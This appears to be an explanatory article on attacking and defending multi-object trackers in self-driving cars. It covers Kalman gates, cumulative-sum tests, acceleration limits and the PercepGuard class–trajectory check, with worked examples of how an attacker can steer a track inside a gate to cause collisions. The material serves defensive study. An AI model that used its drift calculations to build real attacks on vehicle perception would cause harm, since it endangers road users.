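# Defending object tracking with motion plausibility and class–trajectory consistency checks

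## How trackers work and how they are attacked

Object tracking is the task of following things through a sequence of camera images or laser scans (LiDAR) and giving each one a lasting identity. A self-driving car needs it to work out where a pedestrian is heading, which a single image doesn't show. Surveillance systems and drones use the same methods to follow one person or vehicle among many. An attacker who corrupts the tracker's output can make a car brake unnecessarily or hit something. Security researchers have built such attacks since about 2019, as well as defenses that test whether the tracker's output makes physical sense. A *motion plausibility check* tests whether an object's recorded speed, acceleration or path is physically possible. A *class–trajectory consistency check* tests whether an object moves as objects of its labelled class do.

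Most trackers first find the objects in each image and then link them across images, a design called tracking-by-detection. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dominant framework. Autonomous systems use it more often than designs that merge the two steps into one model, according to *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025).

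### One pedestrian through a camera tracker

Suppose a camera on a car films a pedestrian walking along the pavement. The car, which carries the sensors and the tracker, is called the *ego vehicle*. In each frame, a neural network called the detector outputs *detections*, which are boxes that each have a class label such as "person" and a confidence score. The tracker must link this pedestrian's detections into one *track*, the sequence of boxes that the system attributes to one object over time.

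*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes SORT, a simple tracker that many later ones extend. SORT uses only the position and size of the detector's boxes and ignores what the pedestrian looks like, so it depends heavily on the detector. Replacing an older detector with a neural network raised SORT's score from 15.1 to 34.0 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100.

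For each track SORT stores the box's horizontal and vertical centre, its area and its aspect ratio, plus the rate at which the first three change. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, carries these numbers from frame to frame on the assumption that velocity stays constant. One coordinate is enough to show how. Let p be the estimated horizontal position in pixels, v the estimated velocity in pixels per frame, and Δt the time between frames. The predict step is

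p⁻ = p + vΔt,  v⁻ = v

where the minus sign marks a value computed before the new frame's detection comes in. The filter also keeps track of how wrong it may be. P is the variance of the error in position, W the variance of the error in velocity, and C the covariance of the two errors. The predict step changes them as well:

P⁻ = P + 2CΔt + WΔt² + q₁,  C⁻ = C + WΔt + q₂,  W⁻ = W + q₃

The designer sets the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ to allow for real movement that departs from constant velocity. If the pedestrian was at 200 pixels and moving at 3 pixels per frame, the filter predicts 203 pixels in the next frame.

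Next comes *association*, the step that decides which new detection belongs to which existing track. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones. If the pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the new detection is two pixels to the side of the prediction, the IoU is 38/42, or about 0.90. SORT computes the IoU for every pair of detection and track, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, to choose the pairing with the best total. It also rejects any pair whose IoU falls below a set minimum. That minimum is a simple *gate*, a limit on how far a detection may be from the predicted position and still count. Some trackers also compare appearance, but overlap alone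 has performed well. Yang and colleagues tested it against six other distance measures on three datasets and found it the most balanced.

Once the detection has a track, the update step corrects the prediction. Write z for the measured position and R for the variance of the detector's position error. Then

y = z − p⁻,  S = P⁻ + R

K₁ = P⁻/S,  K₂ = C⁻/S

p = p⁻ + K₁y,  v = v⁻ + K₂y

Here y is the *innovation*, the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and S is its predicted variance. The gains K₁ and K₂ set how much of the innovation goes into the position and velocity, respectively. A precise detector (small R) gives high gains, so the track follows the detections closely. The uncertainties then shrink to P = (1 − K₁)P⁻, C = (1 − K₁)C⁻ and W = W⁻ − K₂C⁻, and the cycle repeats.

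For example, with P⁻ = 4, C⁻ = 1.6 and R = 4, the gains are 0.5 and 0.2, so the innovation of 2 pixels moves the position estimate to 204 and the velocity estimate to 3.4. The filter infers the velocity, which is not measured, from position errors. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) illustrates this with a robot on a straight line whose position is the only observable quantity. An attacker who can falsify the measured positions can therefore falsify the velocity estimate too.

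The assumption of constant velocity is crude. Singh, Gottumukkala and Maida (2025), in *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods*, ran five well-known Kalman-filter trackers on short passages of racquetball play. Even the best was off by 31 pixels on average, because the ball keeps bouncing. A large innovation may therefore come from an attack or from an object turning sharply.

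Trackers also need rules for when a track begins and ends. A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, but the system does not rely on the new track until it has matched detections for a few frames. This filters out momentary detector errors. The tracker described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) counts the frames since each track's last match and deletes the track when the count passes a maximum. Until then, the filter keeps predicting the track's position without new detections to correct it, so a pedestrian who walks behind a lamp post can keep the same identity.

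Trackers vary in how quickly they create and delete tracks. SORT deleted a track after a single missed frame. Yang and colleagues got their best overall results with two frames to confirm a track and about one second to drop it. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used values recommended for driving, which come to 6 frames for creation and 60 for deletion at 30 frames per second.

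### What attackers try to achieve

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) distinguish five attack goals in *VOGUES*. Misclassification, hiding and invention target the detector, while hijacking and suppression target the tracker.

| Goal | What goes wrong | A driving consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification attack | The detector gives a real object the wrong class | A stop sign passes for a speed limit sign, and the car speeds up |
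| Hiding | The detector returns no box for a real object | The car hits a pedestrian |
| Invention of an object | The detector returns a box where there is nothing | The car halts for no reason |
| Tracker hijacking | The track moves away from the object it should follow | The vehicle ahead seems to leave the lane, and the car runs into it |
| Suppression of tracking | The tracker returns no tracks at all | The car has no predicted path for someone crossing, and does not brake |

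Hiding an object from the tracker is hard because the tracker is built to tolerate missed detections. If it deletes a track after 60 frames without a detection, an attacker has to fool the detector 60 times in a row. If each frame were an independent trial, an attack that works on 98% of frames would succeed in only about 30% of attempts. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, found a similar difficulty with pedestrian trackers, which keep a lost object's track for about 30 frames. Attacks that hid the object for as many as 20 frames still had trouble reaching a 90% success rate.

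Tracker hijacking gets around this by exploiting the filter's correction step. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's predicted position was 203. Suppose the attacker erases the true box for one frame and plants a false one at 223. The false box has an IoU of 0.33 with the predicted box, so a tracker with a minimum of 0.3 accepts it. The innovation is 20 pixels, which shifts the position estimate to 213 and raises the velocity from 3 to 7 pixels per frame. The attacker then only has to hide the pedestrian for two more frames. In the frame after those, the predicted position is 234, while the pedestrian, still walking at 3 pixels per frame, is at 212. The IoU is only 0.29, so the real detection no longer matches the pedestrian's track.

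Those gains and box sizes are invented, but the number of frames is realistic. On 20 clips from a public driving dataset, Jia and colleagues' attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. After the attack ends, under the driving settings, the hijacked track can coast for another two seconds, and the real object has no confirmed track for a fifth of a second. In one version Jia and colleagues describe, a parked car appears to cut in, which causes an emergency stop. In another, a car ahead appears to move out of the way, which could cause a crash.

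It is less certain how well this would work on real roads. Wang and colleagues point out that Jia's group showed the attack only on recorded video with a single tracked object, and that a real patch would have to erase one box and create another at the same time. A later hijacking attack worked physically, using a projector, but in dark surroundings and against trackers that follow only one object. Cooling-shrinking, the known method for suppressing tracking, also comes from work on single-object trackers, and Lin and colleagues note that it has to alter every frame.

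### Physical, digital and adaptive attackers

A *digital* attacker edits the pixels inside the system after the camera has recorded them. A *physical* attacker changes the scene or interferes with the sensor from outside. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) lists stickers on signs, a screen mounted on the back of a vehicle, projected images, light shone into the lens, and sound waves that disturb the camera's stabilizer. Printed patches and surfaces are also physical attacks. Unlike a digital attacker, a physical one faces limits on the size, position and brightness of the disturbance, and has to cope with changing distance and daylight.

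Researchers disagree about whether the digital attacker is worth defending against. Man and colleagues exclude this attacker, arguing that anyone who can rewrite the camera's output could probably rewrite the car's decisions too, which makes it a problem for intrusion detection. Muller and colleagues include digital attacks as a worst case, reasoning that a defense that survives unlimited pixel changes should do at least as well against a patch. Both positions seem reasonable, but results against digital attacks can't be compared directly with results against physical ones.

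Some attacks use only physical movement, without falsifying any pixels. Wang and colleagues had an attacker walk or drive close to a target and then speed up or brake, so that the attacker's predicted box landed on the target and the tracker assigned the attacker's identity to the target. In simulation, this worked every time against SORT. In real-world trials of simple manoeuvres a person can carry out, it worked in up to 45% of attempts.

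An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. An *adaptive attack* is designed to evade a defense the attacker knows about. An *unaware* attacker may know every parameter of the detector but does not know that a check exists. Man and colleagues define the unaware attacker's goal as finding the weakest disturbance that makes the detector output the wrong class. The adaptive attacker's disturbance must also make the wrong class pass the check. These two aims can conflict, so adaptive attacks tend to fool the detector less often. They are still the better test of a defense, since one used in a mass-produced car is unlikely to stay secret.

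### Checking the output instead of the pixels

Many defenses examine the image for traces of manipulation, which requires assuming something about the manipulation, for example that it is faint or confined to a patch. Man and colleagues argue that this ties each defense to one kind of attack, so every new method of making noise calls for a new defense. The assumption of faintness is especially unsuitable for self-driving cars, because it comes from research in which a human viewer should not notice the change, and no human inspects the frames inside the car.

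The alternative is to check the tracker's output, which is a class label and a sequence of boxes. This doesn't require knowing how the noise was made. Suppose a screen on the back of a car makes the detector label that car a person. The ego vehicle is traveling at 40 miles per hour, and the "person" stays in the middle of the image at roughly the same size. Anything keeping pace with the ego vehicle at that speed is not on foot. The same check works if the false label came from a sticker or a projector. To evade it, the attacker would have to falsify the movement too, but a patch fixed to a car moves with the car.

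Man and colleagues acknowledge that this approach cannot help when the detector never reports an object, because there is no track to inspect. A pedestrian whom the attacker hides halfway across the road leaves a track that breaks off, but finding one hidden from the first frame requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a second sensor.

### Attack detection rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a check works. The *attack detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of benign cases that raise one. Both are needed, because a check that always raises an alarm detects every attack. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

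The false alarm rate needs a unit, because rates per frame, per track and per video are different quantities. A five-second track at 30 frames per second has 150 frames. At a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, 78% of such tracks would raise at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower.

The attack detection rate depends on which attempts count as attacks. Man and colleagues count only those that changed the label. If an attacker changes the label in 90% of attempts and the check catches 95% of those, 4.5% of all attempts change the label undetected.

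## The association gate in a Kalman-filter tracker

A Kalman-filter tracker already has one motion plausibility check, its gate. SORT's gate is a minimum IoU. LiDAR and radar trackers, which work in metres, can instead compare the innovation with its expected spread, and *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* applies the same idea to camera boxes. This comparison adds almost no computation because the filter already computes both quantities. The gate prevents an attacker from making a track jump, but an attacker who moves the track a little in every frame can stay inside it.

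### Deriving the chi-square gate

For a position in two dimensions, the innovation y is a vector and its covariance S is a 2 × 2 matrix. The squared distance between detection and prediction, measured in units of expected error, is

D² = yᵀS⁻¹y

If the filter's model of the motion and noise is right, y is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance S. Rescaling y by the inverse square root of S gives independent standard normal variables, one for each dimension, and D² is the sum of their squares. That sum follows a chi-square distribution. With m measured quantities it has mean m and variance 2m, as Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out. In two dimensions the chance of exceeding a threshold γ is simply

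P(D² > γ) = e^(−γ/2)

A designer who wants to keep 99% of true detections solves e^(−γ/2) = 0.01, which gives γ = 9.21. The tracker then accepts a detection only if D² is at most 9.21.

Suppose the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.5 m along each axis. The gate is then a circle around the predicted position with a radius of 0.5 × √9.21, or about 1.5 m. It rejects 1% of true detections, which at ten frames per second is one every ten seconds for each track. This does little harm, since the tracker can coast through a missed frame. Narrowing the gate to 95% reduces the radius only to 1.2 m and rejects five times as many true detections.

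While a track has no detections, the predict step keeps adding to the variance P⁻, so S grows and the gate widens. This helps the tracker find a pedestrian who comes out from behind a lamp post. It also means that if an attacker hides the object for a few frames, the tracker can then accept a false detection farther from the predicted position.

### Why a gate limits jumps but not drift

In this example, frames are 0.1 s apart and the filter has a fixed position gain of 0.5 and a fixed velocity gain of 0.1. Velocity is in metres per frame, so an innovation of 1 m changes the velocity estimate by 0.1 m per frame, or 1 m/s. In each frame, the attacker hides the real detection and places a false one at a constant distance d from the new prediction, always on the same side.

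After n frames the velocity estimate is wrong by 0.1dn. In each frame the track shifts by 0.5d from the position correction, plus the velocity error that has built up so far. Adding these up gives the total shift:

shift = 0.5dn + 0.1dn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n because the filter carries each false velocity forward. The table uses d = 0.5 m. Its last column gives the average innovation divided by its standard error.

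| Frames attacked | Track shift (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Mean innovation, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.75 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

After one second the track is 4.75 m from where it should be, which is more than a lane width. Every false detection had D² = 1, far below the threshold of 9.21, and 61% of genuine detections fall further from the prediction than that.

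The attacker can stop after five frames instead of ten. By then, the next prediction is 2.0 m from the real object, so the gate rejects the real detection when it reappears and the false track is no longer corrected. If the attacker uses almost the whole gate, with d = 1.5 m, two frames are enough.

The first tracker hijacking attack, which Jia and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in 2020, worked this way. They searched for the false box that lay as far as possible in the chosen direction while still matching the track, so the gate limited how far they could shift the box. They hand-picked their 20 test clips from 100 random ones, half for the parked-car version of the attack and half for the version with a car ahead. The parked-car version needed fewer frames. They varied the filter's noise setting and the rules for creating and deleting tracks, but did not test a narrower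 gate as a defense. By the recursion above, a narrower gate would have forced smaller steps and more frames. Needing more frames makes the attack harder if the patch works only intermittently, but doesn't rule it out.

Real movement can defeat the gate too, as in the attack by Wang and colleagues. Trajectories they computed against SORT also worked on five newer trackers, in up to 93% of simulated attempts. Such movement is physically possible, and a gate wide enough for ordinary braking has to admit it.

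### Testing the innovations over time

Averaging innovations over several frames can reveal a constant push in one direction. If the filter's model is right, innovations have zero mean and are independent from frame to frame. In the example, the mean of n innovations then has a standard error of 0.5/√n m, so a constant innovation of 0.5 m puts the mean √n standard errors from zero. By the tenth frame, that distance is 3.2 standard errors, which exceeds an alarm threshold of three.

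If the errors are normally distributed and no attacker has manipulated them, that threshold gives a false alarm rate of 0.27% per window on each axis. Testing both axes once a second would produce about one false alarm per track every three minutes.

A patient attacker can stay below the threshold. With d = 0.15 m, the track moves 4 m in 19 frames (1.9 seconds). By then the mean innovation is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. A longer window would expose the bias, but only after the track has left its lane.

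A *cumulative-sum detector*, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a window in advance. Murguia and Ruths apply it to z = D², updating a running total in every frame:

total = max(0, previous total + z − b)

The detector raises an alarm and restarts when the total passes a threshold. The bias b must be larger than the average value of z without an attack, which is 2 in two dimensions. Otherwise the total eventually passes any threshold, causing a false alarm. Murguia and Ruths compare this detector with one that tests each measurement separately, and argue that using history helps most against small, persistent attacks.

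This detector helps only partly in the lane example. If an attacker uses the whole gate, z is near 9 in every frame and the total climbs quickly. To avoid an alarm in the long run, the attacker has to keep z at about b or below. With b just above 2, this limits the innovation to about 0.7 m instead of 1.5 m and reduces the shift after ten frames from about 14 m to 6.7 m. However, the drift with d = 0.5 m has z = 1 in every frame, so the total stays at zero. A related detector, which *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) describes as the usual choice, adds up z over a fixed window. It also misses the drift, because the drift produces a sum of 10 over ten frames, while honest detections average 20.

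Squaring the innovation discards its direction, the only feature that reveals this attack. A CUSUM can instead sum signed innovations, with a second CUSUM for the opposite direction. If each innovation is divided by its standard deviation and b, the amount subtracted per frame, is 0.5, the 0.5 m drift adds a net 0.5 per frame and passes a threshold of 4 on the ninth frame. The 0.15 m drift adds 0.3 per frame but loses 0.5, so it never reaches the threshold. Lowering b would catch it but cause more false alarms.

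### Acceleration limits and real swerves

The other obvious check, a limit on acceleration, is nearly the same test in this filter because the velocity estimate changes only through the innovations. A mean innovation of 1 m corresponds to an acceleration of 10 m/s², so the attacker's drift of 0.5 m looks like an object accelerating sideways at 5 m/s².

The statistical test sets its threshold at three standard errors, which over ten frames is 0.47 m and corresponds to an acceleration of 4.7 m/s². A car on a dry road can brake or swerve at about 8 m/s². When it does, its track lags and the innovations settle at 0.8 m in one direction. The test would therefore raise a false alarm within a second or two of the start of a real emergency. A system that responded by discarding the track would lose the car when it most needs to follow it.

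An acceleration limit of 8 m/s² avoids most of those false alarms but lets the 0.5 m drift through. It still roughly halves the largest step available to the attacker, because the gate alone allows a constant innovation equivalent to 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The limit has to apply to an average over several frames, because 0.5 m of noise in a single frame is equivalent to 5 m/s² on each axis and would push about 28% of unattacked frames over the limit.

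The slow drift of 0.15 m corresponds to an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², about what a driver produces in an ordinary lane change. A real car could have driven the falsified track, so no acceleration threshold can distinguish it from a real lane change, and detecting it requires some other kind of evidence.

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) shows what an attacker can do within coarser limits. The target was a system that shows a human driver a red light when the car ahead is too close. Its Kalman filter combines distance and speed measurements from a camera and a radar, and also estimates acceleration. The attacker could change only the camera's measurements and had to keep distance between 0 and 75 m and speed between −30 and 30 m/s, because an anomaly detector might remove values outside those ranges. At each frame,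 the attacker predicted the coming measurements and computed the smallest set of changes that would produce the desired warnings later.

They tested two situations in a driving simulator at 20 frames per second:

- The ego vehicle approached a slower car at 10 m/s. Without the attack, the driver started braking 14.6 m away, and needed 12.8 m. The attack suppressed the red light for half a second, so braking began at 9.6 m and the cars collided.
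- The car ahead was pulling away, and another car followed 7 m behind. The attack produced a false red light for about two seconds. The driver braked, and the car behind, whose driver was assumed to be distracted, ran into the ego vehicle.

In the second case, the attack caused the collision with 1.25 seconds of preparation but not without preparation. A cruder attacker who pushed the measurements to their extremes in every frame also changed the warnings before the intended moment, which could reveal the attack.

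Ma and colleagues left out the step that assigns measurements to tracks, so they did not test a gate, but their results suggest that one would have made a difference. They capped how far the attacker could alter each measurement. In the first situation, the attacker could suppress all ten red warnings only when the cap on speed changes was at least 18 m/s. With a cap of 16 m/s the attacker could suppress four, and with 14 m/s none. A change of 18 m/s means that the camera shows a car pulling away at 8 m/s while the unaltered radar shows it approaching at 10 m/s. In the second situation, the filter's acceleration estimate stayed near −30 m/s² for a short time, which is roughly three times the hardest braking a car can manage. An acceleration limit would have caught that run. An attacker who knew of the limit could add it to the attack's other constraints, but would then probably need more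 time to prepare.

### How far an undetected attacker can push the estimate

Control theorists have studied the same problem for power grids, factories and vehicles. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) considers an attacker who knows the whole system and must not raise the probability of an alarm by more than a tiny amount. The detectors it covers include any weighted sum of D² over past frames. For a large class of systems, such an attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit.

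What matters is whether the system's own dynamics make an old error die away. They do so if every eigenvalue of the matrix that carries the state forward is smaller than 1 in size. For constant velocity the matrix is

A = [1 Δt; 0 1]

and both eigenvalues equal 1. A wrong position stays wrong, and a wrong velocity makes it worse, until honest measurements correct it. If the attacker controls every measurement, no correction comes. The quadratic growth in the lane example is a simple case of this.

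Tests of direction still miss some attacks. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attack that reverses the sign of every innovation. The reversed innovations have the same zero-mean distribution as the unaltered ones, so neither the chi-square detector nor a test of direction is more likely to raise an alarm. To do this against a tracker, the attacker would have to run a copy of the filter on the true detections. The resulting error also drifts randomly, which makes the attack less useful for steering a track into a particular lane.

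One advantage of a gate over a detector that only raises alarms is that the gate discards the offending measurement, so an occasional huge error never enters the track. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) considers attackers who trigger alarms no more often than noise does. Unless the system has other defenses, they can cause arbitrarily large deviations, because an operator who expects some false alarms will not notice theirs.

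Jovanov and Pajic propose that sensors cryptographically authenticate their messages from time to time, so that some measurements are guaranteed to be unaltered. The error then stays bounded or the attacker becomes detectable, even if the attacker knows the schedule. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages was enough for acceptable control. Authentication protects against an attacker who alters data between the camera and the computer, but not against a patch on a car, because the camera would authenticate a genuine image of the patch. For a physical attack, the equivalent would be an occasional measurement from a sensor the attacker cannot affect.

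### Filters that down-weight outliers

A gate gives full weight to a detection just inside its edge and discards one just outside. A *robust filter* instead reduces a detection's weight gradually as its innovation grows. One common method, Huber's rule, leaves innovations below about 1.35 standard deviations unchanged and caps the influence of larger ones at that value.

In the lane example, the rule caps each correction as if the innovation were at most 0.67 m. An attacker who uses the whole gate then shifts the track by 6.4 m in ten frames instead of 14 m. An offset of d = 0.5 m per frame is one standard deviation, so the filter gives it full weight and the track still moves 4.75 m.

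The cap also limits how well the tracker follows real objects. Corrections of 0.67 m limit the change in the velocity estimate to 6.7 m/s². A car braking at 8 m/s² would drop steadily behind its track, and its detections would eventually fall outside the gate. A designer can raise the filter's gains to prevent this, but each false detection then moves the track further.

Neither Jia and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their attacks against a filter of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who varied the noise setting R in the update equations. A larger R makes the filter trust all detections less, not only the suspicious ones. Over the range that designers normally use, the attack still needed only two to three frames on average. With a single attacked frame, it succeeded 30% of the time at R = 0.01 and 50% at R = 0.1, so trusting detections less gave no protection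 in that case.

### Trackers without an explicit gate

Some newer trackers have no Kalman filter and therefore no innovation to test. They carry each object forward as a *query*, a list of learned numbers that encodes its appearance and movement. A neural network compares the queries with the next image, updates them, and matches each one to an object. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu et al., 2026) presents two attacks on five trackers of this type. Query flooding creates high-confidence false objects that use up the tracker's limited number of queries. Memory corruption changes the queries of real objects so that they no longer resemble their earlier versions.

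The table gives results on a pedestrian dataset with about 21 people per frame. The HOTA score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps their identities. The attacker made faint changes to the pixels of a single frame. "With noise" means the defender added random noise to the image before tracking.

| Tracker | No attack | Flooding | Flooding, with noise | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, with noise |
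|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 57.0 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 37.3 | 53.4 | 41.7 | 53.5 |

Two other simple defenses, a slight blur and random color changes, scored within about 1.2 points of the noise defense. All three helped MeMOTR a good deal but hardly helped MOTR. Bouzidi and colleagues did not optimize the attack to survive the filtering, so these results apply to an attacker unaware of the defense. Their tables also give no score for a defended tracker on clean video, so any loss of accuracy in normal use is unknown.

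The damage can outlast the attacked frame. In one example with MeMOTR, flooding a single frame made the tracker drop every track, and it did not start new ones until 15 frames later, although the frames in between were clean. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to the queries, which carry the corruption forward, and argue that trackers with a separate association step keep such errors from spreading because they match objects afresh in each frame. That seems to overstate the advantage of a separate step, because a Kalman filter also carries a false velocity forward, and the tracks that Jia and colleagues hijacked could last for 60 frames.

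The scores also don't show that a gate would have helped, because the experiment included no Kalman-filter tracker for comparison. The older hijacking attack lowered MOTRv2's score in dense crowds only from 59.6 to 58.3, but that attack targets a motion model, which MOTRv2 does not have. The physical version of the new attacks exists only in simulation. When sound waves or electromagnetic interference at the camera were simulated for three frames, memory corruption lowered the scores in the table's first column by about 6 to 16 points.

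A designer could still run a Kalman filter on the boxes that a query tracker produces and test the filter's innovations, which would expose a track that jumps. When the tracker drops all its tracks at once, as MeMOTR did, there are no innovations to test, so the check would have to treat the sudden loss itself as suspicious.

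## PercepGuard and the check of class against trajectory

A gate or an acceleration limit tests whether an ordinary object could have moved as the track did. A car driving at a steady 40 mph passes both tests. It still passes if an attacker has made the detector label it "person", because neither test checks whether the motion fits the label. PercepGuard, a defense that Man and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2023, predicts an object's class from its track alone and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

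### How PercepGuard classifies a track

PercepGuard never examines the image. In each frame it receives the tracked object's box as four numbers, b = (x, y, h, w). These are the two coordinates of the centre, the height and the width, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, turns them into a class:

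1. The network combines the new box bᵢ with its memory of the earlier boxes, gᵢ₋₁, to get an updated memory gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁). The function R is the same in every frame.
2. A final layer converts gᵢ into a probability for each class, for example 78% for "car" and 5% for "person".
3. PercepGuard compares the most probable class with the detector's label. If they differ and the track has reached a minimum length, it raises an alarm.

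The network is small, with 50 memory units, and needs only its latest memory, so each new box costs a single update.

The network learns from labelled tracks, so nobody has to write rules for how a person moves. Man and colleagues first checked that the classes differ enough for this to work. In BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos from the United States, cars cluster in the middle of the image, while pedestrians appear at the sides, more often on the right, where the nearer pavement is. Over five frames, a car that starts in the middle tends to stay there, while a pedestrian drifts to the right as the vehicle carrying the camera approaches. A person's box is also tall and narrow, unlike a car's. The network can therefore use shape and position as well as motion.

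### The car ahead at 40 mph

In the earlier example of a car labelled "person", the box keeps its size in the middle of the image while the ego vehicle follows at 40 mph. A pedestrian standing in front of a stationary ego vehicle also produces a steady box in the middle. The camera cannot separate the two cases by motion, because it measures movement relative to the ego vehicle. What differs is the object's own speed:

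object's speed = ego speed + relative speed

| Situation | Ego speed (mph) | Relative speed (mph) | Object's speed (mph) | Size of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, labelled "person" | 40 | 0 | 40 | Constant |
| Pedestrian in front of a waiting ego vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Constant |
| Pedestrian standing in the road ahead | 40 | −40 | 0 | Grows quickly |
| Car ahead in a crawling queue, labelled "person" | 2 | 0 | 2 | Constant |

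At 40 mph, the ego vehicle covers about 18 m per second. A pedestrian standing 30 m ahead would be 12 m away a second later, and their bounding box would be 2.5 times as tall. If the box labeled "person" stays the same size instead, the object must also be moving at 40 mph.

To use this, Man and colleagues append the ego vehicle's velocity to each box, which gives the network seven numbers per frame instead of four. Another version also includes the object's relative velocity, from LiDAR or radar, for a total of ten. The network learns from the training tracks which combinations of box and speed occur for each class, without having the sum programmed into it.

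The ego vehicle's speed is more useful than relative velocity because it cannot be reliably inferred from the boxes. The network can estimate relative velocity from how a box grows or shrinks, so a second measurement adds little.

The check cannot resolve the case in the last row of the table. Two miles per hour is a reasonable walking pace, so only the shape of the box would show that the object is a car.

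### False alarms on benign video

Man and colleagues trained one network on BDD100K with five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks) and another on video from the driving simulator Carla with three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs). They trained both networks on correct boxes and tested them on boxes from the YOLOv3 detector.

The network misclassified 5% of benign tracks on BDD100K and 8% on the simulated video. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the detector, which was trained on real photographs and placed its boxes less accurately in simulated scenes. Adding the velocities left the rate at about 8%. When they trained the network in simulation and tested it on BDD100K, the false alarm rate was 17%. They suggest training first on plentiful simulated data and then adjusting the network with a smaller set of real video.

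A false-alarm rate of 5% per track is high for a car. BDD100K's tracking videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or roughly 80 per clip. If the rate held for all of them, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms every 40 seconds of driving. Because of such errors, Man and colleagues recommend sending the planning software a warning instead of an instruction to ignore the object.

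The false-alarm rate could also be higher in use. In the experiments, the researchers linked boxes across frames by matching them to the hand-labelled ones, so the tracks probably had fewer identity switches than a working tracker would produce. The live version also repeats its comparison after every new box, so a long track has many chances to raise a false alarm.

An independent test found more errors. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the published PercepGuard code as a comparison for their own defense. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 23.3% per object sequence. The network often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. Some sequences had missing frames, which made an object appear to jump and so to move faster than it did. Yu and colleagues also think that boxes distorted by attacks had biased the network towards vehicles during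 training. If so, the 23.3% partly reflects how they trained the network and may overstate the problem. Missing frames, however, are normal for any detector.

The time PercepGuard needs is also uncertain. Its accuracy on benign tracks levelled off at four or five frames, which Man and colleagues equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But both datasets run at five frames per second, so five frames in the experiment lasted about a second.

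The network receives no timestamps, so the frame rate affects its estimate of speed as well as the delay. At 30 frames per second, an object moves only a sixth as far between boxes, and a network trained at the slower rate would underestimate its speed. A designer could feed the network every sixth frame and wait about a second for an answer, during which a car at 40 mph travels 18 m instead of 3 m. Or the designer could retrain it on faster video, but five frames would then contain much less movement, which might be too little to classify the object.

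### Attacks that also reshape the box

For the main attack experiments, Man and colleagues simulated a patch on a car that makes the detector label it "person". Their attacker knows every parameter of the detector and, in the adaptive version, of PercepGuard too. The attacker searches for a sequence of patch patterns Δ that minimizes

‖Δ‖ + 100 × (label gap) + 100 × (track gap)

The label gap is the detector's highest confidence in any other class minus its confidence in "person", taken in the frame where this difference is largest. The track gap is the same difference in PercepGuard's output. An attack changes the label when the label gap is zero or less, and also evades the check when the track gap is zero or less too. The unaware attacker leaves out the track gap.

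The images were 416 pixels on each side. The last column is the share that changed the label × (1 − attack detection rate).

| Attacker | Patch (pixels) | Label changed | Detected | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 20 × 20 | 83.5% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Unaware | 40 × 40 | 89.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Unaware | 60 × 60 | 92.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 20 × 20 | 73.3% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
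| Adaptive | 40 × 40 | 80.5% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| Adaptive | 60 × 60 | 87.6% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

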